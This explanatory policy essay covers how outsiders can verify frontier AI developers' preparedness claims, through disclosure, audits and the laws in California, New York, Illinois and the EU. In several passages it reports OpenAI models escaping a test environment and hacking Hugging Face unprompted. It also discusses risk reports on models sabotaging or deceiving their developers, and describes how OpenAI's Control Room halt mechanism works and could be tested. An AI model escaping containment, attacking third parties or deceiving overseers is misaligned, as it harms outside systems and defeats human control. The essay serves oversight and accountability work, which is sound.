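# Verifying what frontier AI developers say about their preparedness: public disclosure, third-party audit and independent oversight

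## Preparedness claims and why outsiders cannot check them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Definitions of the frontier vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes any model whose performance is no more than a year behind the best, and any company that trains such models or significantly extends what they can do. Laws use measures such as revenue and training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model.

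Frontier AI developers say they are building something that could do severe harm. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, for example, or sabotage the work of the people relying on it. The developers also say they are ready for this, and they call that readiness preparedness. OpenAI (2023) used the word in the title of its first policy on catastrophic risks.

Preparedness includes testing for dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can give someone with an undergraduate science degree serious help towards a chemical weapon. It also includes safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and checks on who gets access. Developers also have to protect the model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the filters. Preparedness also covers internal deployment, a developer's use of a model inside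 the company, which can start well before a release or happen without one. Finally, a developer needs to be able to respond to incidents and to hold back a release or stop a training run.

### Where the claims appear

Claims about preparedness reach the public in four kinds of document, and the same claim looks different in each. For example, a hypothetical company might claim that its model, Heron, gives amateurs no meaningful help in making a biological weapon.

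The claim would appear in the company's safety framework only as a rule. A safety framework is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model shows them. The company might write, "If a model can meaningfully help an amateur make a biological weapon, we will not release it until our safeguards prevent this." This is a commitment, but it contains no information about Heron. The rules in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* are similar. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and at the "Critical" threshold it also requires safeguards during development. Much depends on what OpenAI counts as sufficient. An internal advisory group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

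Heron would first appear in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and safeguards. The company might report that Heron scored 41% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting on which specialists score 60%, and that its filters stopped 97 of 100 attempts to extract dangerous instructions. OpenAI promised in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* to keep publishing its preparedness findings with each frontier release.

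A risk report is a written argument about how much danger a developer's models pose at a given date. The invented company's version might read: "As of 1 June, the risk that any of our models, released or not, helps an amateur make a biological weapon is low." Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), provides for a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's public models, plus internal models that the company thinks could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic must also explain whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run of the format, reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe.

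A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim about Heron would be at the top, and it would depend on the claims that Heron lacks certain knowledge, that the filters catch what knowledge it has, and that nobody can steal the weights and remove the filters. A sceptical reader can then point to the step that fails. In practice the categories overlap. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes its argument about misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

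The 41% is the easiest of these statements to check, because anyone with the model and the test could run the test again. "Low" is much harder to check because it rests on dozens of measurements and judgements, most of which the company never shares.

### Why outsiders start blind

Outsiders can query a released model and read what the company publishes. But Brundage and colleagues note in their 2026 paper that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, whether its result holds more generally, or whether the company softened or withheld bad news. Sometimes the model is not public. For example, one model in Anthropic's August report, which the company calls Model 2, was its most capable at the time and ran only inside Anthropic.

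Companies sometimes disclose their own lapses. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late, and that some of its tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the effect on safety to be minimal. Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but outsiders had to rely on the company for both the list of lapses and the judgement that they were minor, and could not tell whether the list was complete.

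Some of the missing evidence should stay unpublished. A detailed account of how a model might help someone build a weapon could itself help them do so, and a full description of a filter makes it easier to get around. Training methods are valuable trade secrets. Anthropic lists legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy among its grounds for redacting a risk report, and promises to disclose that each redaction exists. These grounds are reasonable, but outsiders cannot tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

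The problem remains when a company gives an outsider access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave METR, a research group that evaluates frontier models, a high level of access for the study. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers know this because METR had kept the right to tell them, but they still cannot retrace its reasoning. This matters here because METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

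The developer also benefits from finding that Heron is safe, since a finding that it is dangerous would delay the launch and might bring in regulators. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and they describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. The conflict can bias results even if nobody lies. Preparedness work involves many small choices about which test to run, how hard to push the model and when to stop looking, and a team with a launch date will tend to make them in ways that favor a finding of safety.

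Companies can best defend assessing themselves by arguing that they understand their systems better than anyone else does. This is largely true, and a good reason to want their assessments. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, grants that privileged access can make self-assessment thorough and can produce documents for others to examine later. But that access does not make the result credible to anyone else. Most people with enough access to judge a preparedness claim work for the company making it, and outsiders who are independent enough to be believed usually can't get that access.

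### Verification, evaluation, assessment and audit

Most proposals for closing that gap involve letting somebody check, but the vocabulary for checking is inconsistent. Bogen complains that people use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably, and so expect different things from the same exercise. The definitions in Brundage and colleagues' 2026 paper are the most useful available for frontier AI.

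Verification means checking whether a specific claim is true. Someone who reruns the laboratory test on Heron and gets 41% has verified the score. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation that runs it, whether or not anyone has made a claim about them. Giving Heron a harder test that the company never tried is evaluation, and so is studying how the company decides what to release. Assessment means any work that involves verification, evaluation or both.

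An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment of an organisation's records, technology and claims, carried out by a qualified party so that other people can rely on the conclusion. The auditor judges whether the organisation's statements are accurate, whether it meets some standard, or both. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must come from outside the company and have deep, secure access to non-public information. A professor who spends a month probing the public version of Heron has carried out an assessment, possibly a very good one, but not a frontier AI audit.

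An audit of this kind includes evaluation because a company can pass verification by claiming very little. A company that claims only to have "thought about safety" before a release will pass any such check. The auditor therefore also has to compare what the company does with a standard the company did not write for the occasion, such as a law or industry best practice.

Audits also differ in how much confidence they justify, which Brundage and colleagues propose to grade with four AI Assurance Levels. Much of that confidence depends on the reviewer's independence, which involves more than who employs the reviewer. Bogen asks who controls which systems the reviewer examines, which questions the reviewer may ask and what the public gets to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), for example, wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR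 rather than Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted nothing. But Anthropic had the right to veto publication, and the reviewers worked solely from the company's own internal report, so they could test Anthropic's argument but had little means of testing the facts behind it.

### From verifiable claims to "trust but verify"

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had little way of telling whether any of them kept to those principles. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that people can test against evidence and argument. The paper drew a comparison with airline passengers, who trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the technology, laws and institutions around it rather than its publicity about safety. One of the paper's proposals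 was third-party auditing, in which an outsider sees the private information and reports on whether the developer's claims are accurate.

The first safety frameworks were voluntary. Anthropic published the earliest in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Lawmakers in California (with SB 53), New York and the European Union then built on these documents.

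Frameworks are far more specific than ethical principles, but the companies that write them can also change them. Anthropic had reached the ninth version of its framework by July 2026. The largest revision, in February 2026, ended a commitment to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about such constraints than to keep a commitment that the company would not follow in practice. That seems right, though it is awkward that this became clear two and a half years after the first version.

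In May 2024, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to publish safety frameworks, to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. They also promised to be open with the public about how they did this, except where the information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. The text names no one but the companies to decide when this exception applies. The signatories agreed to have both staff and outsiders attack their models to find flaws, to encourage third parties to find and report problems, and to share details too sensitive to publish with trusted actors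 such as their home governments, "as appropriate". But the text does not require anyone outside a company to check whether it keeps to its own framework. The signatories promised only to explain how, "if at all", governments, academics and the public are involved in checking this.

In September 2024, the month he vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked three scholars to lead a study of how the state should govern AI. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and took "trust but verify" as its motto. It argued that policy should draw on what developers know, since they know the most, and that independent parties should be able to confirm what developers say. The report called for much more disclosure, citing a 2024 index on which major developers scored an average of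 31% for openness about how they mitigate risks. But it held that disclosure alone would not be enough.

Bommasani and colleagues rely mainly on historical evidence. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but from 1954 the companies paid for public statements that stressed scientific uncertainty. The first American warning label, in 1966, was a single mild line, and the major legal settlement came only in 1998. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with considerable accuracy, but the company kept calling such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence sooner in both industries.

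The comparison is harsh on AI developers, and nobody has shown that any of them ran such a campaign. But it may understate how hard their claims are to check. Scientists outside the tobacco and oil companies could study smokers and the atmosphere without the companies' help, and by the 1950s they had good evidence linking smoking to lung cancer. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased model unless its developer allows it.

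Some critics of disclosure rules worry about security and trade secrets, while others expect "transparency washing", in which companies publish more but change nothing. Bommasani and colleagues reply to the first group that industry norms are still so immature that developers could disclose much more with little harm, starting with what their competitors already know. They concede to the second group that transparency does not guarantee accountability, but argue that public disclosure has the best chance of leading to it because journalists, researchers and governments can all use the information.

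They also give a reason for outside checking that applies even when a company is candid. Developers do not fully understand their own models, so they can disclose only what they have found. Thousands of outside researchers, with different backgrounds and no contract with the developer, will look where its own staff did not. At the time of the report, many companies' terms of service put such researchers at risk of losing their accounts or facing legal action, and the scholars recommended a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith.

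## How consulting the public differs from disclosure that can be checked

Frontier developers often ask outsiders for their views, which is called stakeholder engagement. They survey the public, appoint advisory councils, hold forums for experts and publish policy papers. A checkable disclosure, by contrast, is a published statement specific enough that someone else, given stated evidence, could show it to be false.

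Consulting people mostly brings information into a company, whereas disclosure sends it out, but companies tend to present both as openness. OpenAI, for example, says in its *Preparedness Framework* that it consults experts inside and outside the company partly "to build confidence that we are meeting our commitments". Consultation can justify that confidence only if the experts see the records that would reveal a broken commitment.

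### A test for checkable disclosure

A checkable disclosure needs a specific claim, a date and scope, named evidence, someone outside the company who can see that evidence, and a consequence if the claim is false.

A disclosure can be checked only if its claims could turn out to be false. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" that the company is building towards. That may be an honest description of early work, but it is hard to imagine a finding that would contradict it.

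Without the dates of a training pause and a list of the affected runs, even someone with the developer's logs would not know which entries to check. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI later said it had paused some training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, which train a model by rewarding success, were still on hold, while smaller ones continued. TechSpot complained that OpenAI never said when its slowdown had started or would end.

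Naming the evidence in advance also prevents arguments over whether a commitment applies. In its framework, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified strong enough safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (2026) reports that, after the July incident, outside experts suggested OpenAI's models might already have crossed that threshold. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the threshold, since the experts could not have made this argument otherwise. But the threshold is described only in words, with no particular test attached, so people could agree on what the models had done and still disagree about whether OpenAI had to halt development.

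Some of the evidence should stay secret, so the person who sees it does not have to be a member of the public. But that person must be free to report that the developer's claim is wrong.

The consequence could be a fine, a withdrawn product or a correction, and it depends partly on where a promise appears. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for its legal obligations, and said that the *Preparedness Framework* also covers practices that go beyond what the law requires. Breaking one of those extra promises may harm only OpenAI's reputation, although some laws also punish false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk.

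### Rewriting a vague promise

OpenAI's rule against deploying a highly capable model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks is a good candidate for rewriting. Applied to Heron, the hypothetical model from the previous section, it would read: "We will not release Heron until we have sufficiently minimised the risk that it helps an amateur make a biological weapon." A checkable version might be:

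> "Before each release of Heron in 2027, a laboratory that we name here will make 1,000 attempts to get past the filters on the exact version we intend to release. If more than five attempts produce usable instructions for a biological agent on the attached list, we will not release that version. The laboratory will keep the transcripts, decide which attempts succeeded and publish the count without needing our permission. If we release a version that failed, or one the laboratory did not test, our contract with the laboratory requires us to withdraw it within 24 hours."

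This is far from proof that Heron is safe. Five may be too many, and a thousand attempts by one laboratory may not find what millions of users would. The promise also covers only the filters, so the company would need a separate one for the security of the model weights. But critics can now dispute the number or the choice of laboratory, whereas the word "sufficiently" gives them very little to dispute.

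A promise worded loosely enough to fit any test result is almost useless to everyone but the company that made it. Companies have a respectable reason to prefer vague wording, since nobody knows which tests will be informative a year from now, and a fixed number could tie a developer to a bad test. But they can address this by dating a specific promise and explaining any change to it.

### What engagement produces

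Consultations can change decisions. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes OpenAI's survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. OpenAI compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants from its models. The respondents mostly agreed with the Model Spec. Where they did not, OpenAI changed some passages and rejected or postponed other changes. It also published the data.

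Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, described an earlier joint exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023). About 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the list it used in training Claude 3.

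Both exercises had a clear date and scope, and OpenAI's data let outsiders check its summary of what people said. But neither is evidence of preparedness, because a survey of how a chatbot should behave contains no claim about whether the chatbot can help someone make a weapon or whether a thief could copy its weights.

Advisory councils can come closer to disclosure that can be checked, because a company can show members information that it would not publish. In December 2025 OpenAI announced a Frontier Risk Council. *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (Coulton, 2025) describes it as an advisory group of experienced cyber defenders and security practitioners who would work closely with OpenAI's teams. They could well improve the company's safeguards. But unless they can choose which records to inspect and publish what they find, the public learns only that OpenAI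 has advisers. There seems to be no public example of OpenAI changing a decision on this council's advice.

Closed forums for experts have a similar weakness. A developer may show specialists detailed results and get useful criticism, but if the specialists must keep the discussion confidential, nobody else can tell whether the results supported the company's public claims.

Policy papers are mostly about what governments and the industry should do. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, for example, calls on governments to require developers and users of AI to secure the systems they control. In another policy statement, OpenAI promised to advocate for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. An outsider could look for evidence of this advocacy, but that evidence would not show whether OpenAI could stop its own models.

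*Democratic governance* does include some facts that outsiders could check. OpenAI wrote that its models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test, got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised both OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems. It also wrote that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face. Hugging Face presumably has its own records of the attack and could contradict OpenAI's account of what happened on Hugging Face's systems, but it has no records of what happened inside OpenAI or of the models' instructions.

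### What audits leave open

An auditor can confirm that Heron's filters stopped 97 of 100 attempts. Whether 97 is enough depends partly on how people weigh a small chance of disaster against the model's benefits, and auditors have no special authority on that. They also can't settle whether a company should spend its next month of testing on biological weapons or on chatbots that encourage self-harm. These questions depend on who would be harmed, and those people can often describe the harm better than the developer can.

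An audit that ignores the public's concerns can check the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people, or do more to protect AI companies than the public. One of its examples is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Asking job applicants about their concerns before setting the scope might have helped.

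### Participation without power

Critics have long complained that consultation can make a decision look legitimate without giving the people consulted any power over it. Sherry Arnstein, who had worked on citizen participation in American urban programmes, gave the classic account in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Its eight rungs run from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Arnstein counted both consultation, the fourth rung, and placation, the fifth, as tokenism. In consultation, people can speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. In placation, a few chosen people join a committee, but officials can still overrule them. Citizens begin to share power only on the sixth rung, partnership, where they can negotiate.

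The OpenAI and Anthropic surveys would be on the fourth rung, and a council like OpenAI's on the fifth at best. Sloane, Moss and colleagues applied the complaint to AI in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020). They warned of "participation-washing", in which companies take people's time and knowledge and use their involvement to make a system look fair, while giving them little influence over it.

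In reply to Arnstein, Collins and Ison argued in *Dare We Jump off Arnstein's Ladder?* (2006) that the ladder reduces participation to a contest for power, whereas people facing a new problem may not yet agree on what the problem is, and can learn about it from each other. This fits frontier AI rather well. It is also unclear which citizens should have control. A thousand survey respondents have no mandate to decide whether a company releases a model that might help with weapons, and an elected government has a better claim. The disability rights principle is a small example of consultation changing something.

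These replies justify consulting people, but not treating consultation as evidence of preparedness. A company could listen to everyone it invites, act on much of what they say, and still have filters that fail. The charge of participation-washing is fair when a company answers a question about its filters by pointing to its advisory council. It is much less fair to an exercise like OpenAI's survey, where the company published the input and said which changes it had accepted and which it had not.

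### Three claims from November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made three claims that are much more specific than most. OpenAI said it could stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model, and a 14-day wait before the company uses certain new models for some kinds of research.

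| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would refute it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI can stop model output within 35 seconds | Time-stamped logs of every halt, surprise drills, and a full inventory of research jobs | A halt that took longer, or a covered job that the system could not stop | OpenAI |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining by at least six weeks | Training plans from before the decision, minutes of the decision, and logs of what its computers ran | An earlier plan that already had the run starting in January, or a start before the six weeks were up | Anthropic, and perhaps its embedded evaluators; cloud suppliers may hold part of it |
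| Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for capabilities research | The date training ended, a list of the models covered, and logs of internal use | Capabilities research with a covered model during the 14 days | Anthropic, and perhaps its embedded evaluators |

OpenAI wrote in *Control Room* that its system of the same name "halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene", and repeated the figure on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the mechanism. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop. The next time that job asks a model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it does not. The delay of up to 35 seconds arises because the software checks a temporary store of permissions that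 can be slightly out of date. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses the requests by default.

This claim has the virtue that a single slow halt would refute it, but the parties would first have to agree on when timing starts. In OpenAI's wording, the time runs from the decision to intervene, while in 凤凰网's it runs from when Control Room receives the order. If an order took 20 seconds to arrive and the job stopped 30 seconds later, the claim would be false under OpenAI's wording but true under 凤凰网's.

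OpenAI wrote that Control Room connects every research job that runs a model, but 凤凰网 reported that the mechanism covered all frontier research jobs and that OpenAI was still extending it to others. These statements about scope may describe different parts of the system. OpenAI's public products have separate shutdown arrangements.

An outside tester should choose difficult cases. Since the permission check happens when a job makes its next request, one good test would be to order a halt in the middle of a very long answer. Another would be to let a model start a program on a different machine, then stop the model and see whether the program keeps running. If it did, that would not refute a claim about model output, but it would show how much protection stopping the output provides. The 35 seconds also exclude the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act. Olivier (2026), in *Après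 les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, mentions an earlier alert at OpenAI that did not lead to the expected stop. A log of alerts, including those after which nobody ordered a halt, would therefore be at least as informative as a log of halts.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, "from November to January". The main purpose of the six-week delay was to improve the security of the model weights and the quality of the model's alignment. Amodei added that no incident had prompted it. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic would extend the delay if needed.

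A January start date is not enough to confirm a delay, because it doesn't show when the run would otherwise have started. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, posted the passage to the forum LessWrong, where a commenter called Archimedes asked whether anyone could tell if this was "safety-washing". Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. Other commenters replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause, and that Anthropic would lose trust for very little gain. These are fairly good reasons to think that Amodei is telling the truth, but they can't replace a dated plan showing that the run was due to start in November.

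The reason for the delay is harder to check than the delay itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that are not obvious. Minutes of the decision would help outsiders check the reason. A statement of the higher standard that Anthropic says it now requires would also help, because outsiders could then ask in January whether the company had met it.

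Anthropic may already have suitable checkers. Amodei wrote that the company had begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access like an employee's. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocates a similar arrangement. The evaluators could confirm the delay if Anthropic lets them see the plans and publish a finding. Anthropic could also plausibly face consequences for a false statement. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the essay appeared, and American securities law lets investors sue over false statements that matter to a company's value.

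After training each model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz reports that Amodei called the wait experimental and described it as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that builds better AI without human guidance.

Nobody can check whether Anthropic keeps this pledge until a model covered by it finishes training. Even then, the result will depend on definitions. Developers save copies of a model during training, and the wait would achieve little if staff may use a copy from the day before training ends. Capabilities research is also hard to define, because an engineer who asks the model to fix a fault in training software may be helping both safety research and the next model. Anthropic could make the pledge much easier to check by publishing the dates when each model's training ended and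 capabilities research began, and by letting an embedded evaluator compare those dates with the usage logs.

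## What developers must publish about their preparedness

No law appears to require Anthropic to publish those dates. But large frontier developers have had some legal duties to publish since California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. New York and Illinois will add more in January 2027, and the European Union has its own rules. Each jurisdiction had to decide what developers should make public, what they should show only to officials and what they could keep private.

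### The argument over what is owed

The simplest argument for publication is that developers impose risks on people who never agreed to them. SB 53 deals with incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage. Most victims would have no contract with the developer. Unlike drug trial participants, who hear about the risks first and can refuse, they could not opt out of an incident such as an epidemic.

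Frontier developers can't ask everyone they put at risk for consent, so they should at least tell people enough to object. People impose small risks on strangers all the time without publishing reports, for example by driving, but drivers follow rules made by elected governments and take a test that someone else marks. Frontier developers mostly write their own rules and judge their own test results.

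On this view, the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, should publish its estimate of the risk, the level of risk it would refuse to take, Heron's test results, and any serious incidents. The same would apply if the company never released Heron, since someone could still steal it. The public doesn't need the wording of the attacks that got past the filters.

Policymakers also need evidence because it makes them less likely to act too early or too late. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, describes this as an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm.

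By this argument, developers should disclose a lot of detail, including results on unreleased models and reports of incidents that happened to do no harm. They wouldn't strictly have to publish it, because a government office could read everything in secret and help write good laws while the people at risk learned nothing. Publication helps mainly because outsiders can notice things a small office would miss.

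Attackers could exploit weapons knowledge and filter designs if developers published them. Incident reports can be dangerous to publish too, because they may describe a security flaw in someone else's website that nobody has fixed yet. California's legislature exempted such reports from public-records law because they could "threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". Confidentiality may also make companies more candid, since engineers will write more guardedly if they expect a report to be made public.

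These are good reasons to keep attack methods from the public, but much weaker ones to keep them from officials, who already handle military and medical secrets. Trade secrecy can justify withholding how a company trained Heron, but not the fact that its filters failed. Model weights are the clearest example of what should stay inside the company, because every extra copy is another that could be stolen, and officials can test a model without holding a copy.

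The three arguments conflict less than they seem to. Together they support publishing a company's rules, its main results, its estimate of the risk and whether a serious incident has happened. Officials should also get the unredacted evidence and the details of incidents and internal deployment. It is harder to settle who should decide what gets published in doubtful cases.

### California's SB 53

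California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has begun training such a model. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

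Training compute is an imperfect measure of how dangerous a model is. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that the threshold missed the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests indicated that outsiders could hijack them far more easily than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. As training becomes more efficient, a more capable and riskier model could also fall below the threshold.

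A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally gets around the developer's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

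By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must also publish a transparency report. A smaller developer's report needs little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must add summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its framework, all of which can go in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, Heron's developer could probably write that its tests found the model gave amateurs no meaningful help, and leave out the 41% score and the name of the test.

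A developer must publish a transparency report only when it makes a model available to others. Anthropic didn't have to publish one for Model 2, because the model ran only inside the company. A large developer instead sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it specifies. The public doesn't see these summaries.

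Developers also have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the same office. The term covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

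If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. From 2027 the office will send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and must keep the unredacted version for five years. But the law does not provide for routine checks on whether redactions were necessary.

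Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company classed as a large developer. A large developer can face a penalty for breaking its own framework, failing to report an incident or making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

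### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a tougher version of the RAISE Act than the one that will take effect. According to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the first version required reasonable safeguards and prohibited developers from releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed that text before it took effect. The replacement copies much of SB 53, including its definitions and its list of ten topics that a developer's framework must cover.

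New York's requirements still differ from California's in some ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each matter. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White) calls the deadline for incident reports a marked departure from California's. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or knowing enough to reasonably believe that it has. The state must also agree to the developer's schedule for summaries of internal-use risk, whereas a developer in California can set its own.

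A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will run the system, and the large developers will pay for it. The office can write rules, and it may consider requiring developers to report or publish more than the statute requires. This power may matter more than the 72-hour deadline, because the office could fill gaps without waiting for the legislature.

Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It adopts the 72-hour deadline and requires developers to send incident reports to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Developers don't have to publish a framework until January 2028, when they must also start hiring an outside auditor each year. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This is useful because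 researchers could collect and compare every developer's summaries automatically, but it won't make a summary that leaves out the test score any easier to check.

The law firm DLA Piper's note *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) suggests that the three laws may act as a national standard. That seems plausible, because a framework published for California can be read anywhere. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same focus on published safety frameworks in bills from Michigan and Massachusetts, and reports that a possible federal bill is drawing on it.

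### The European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act binds developers of the most capable general-purpose models but leaves much of the detail to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply, and signing is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories. Meta declined to sign, so it has to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. The Act's safety rules apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

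Signatories to the Code give the AI Office much more than they have to publish. The office gets the whole framework and, by the time a model goes on the European market, a full report on the model's risks and safeguards. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A European official could therefore read the full reasoning about Heron, while a European citizen relying on the Code alone might see less than a Californian does.

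The Code also requires fuller incident reports than California does. California's form covers the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, a report under the Code must include the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and an analysis of the root cause. Signatories must also look for incidents in news reports, research papers and incident databases. The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Updates are due at least every four weeks after that, and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025 (MLex, 2025).

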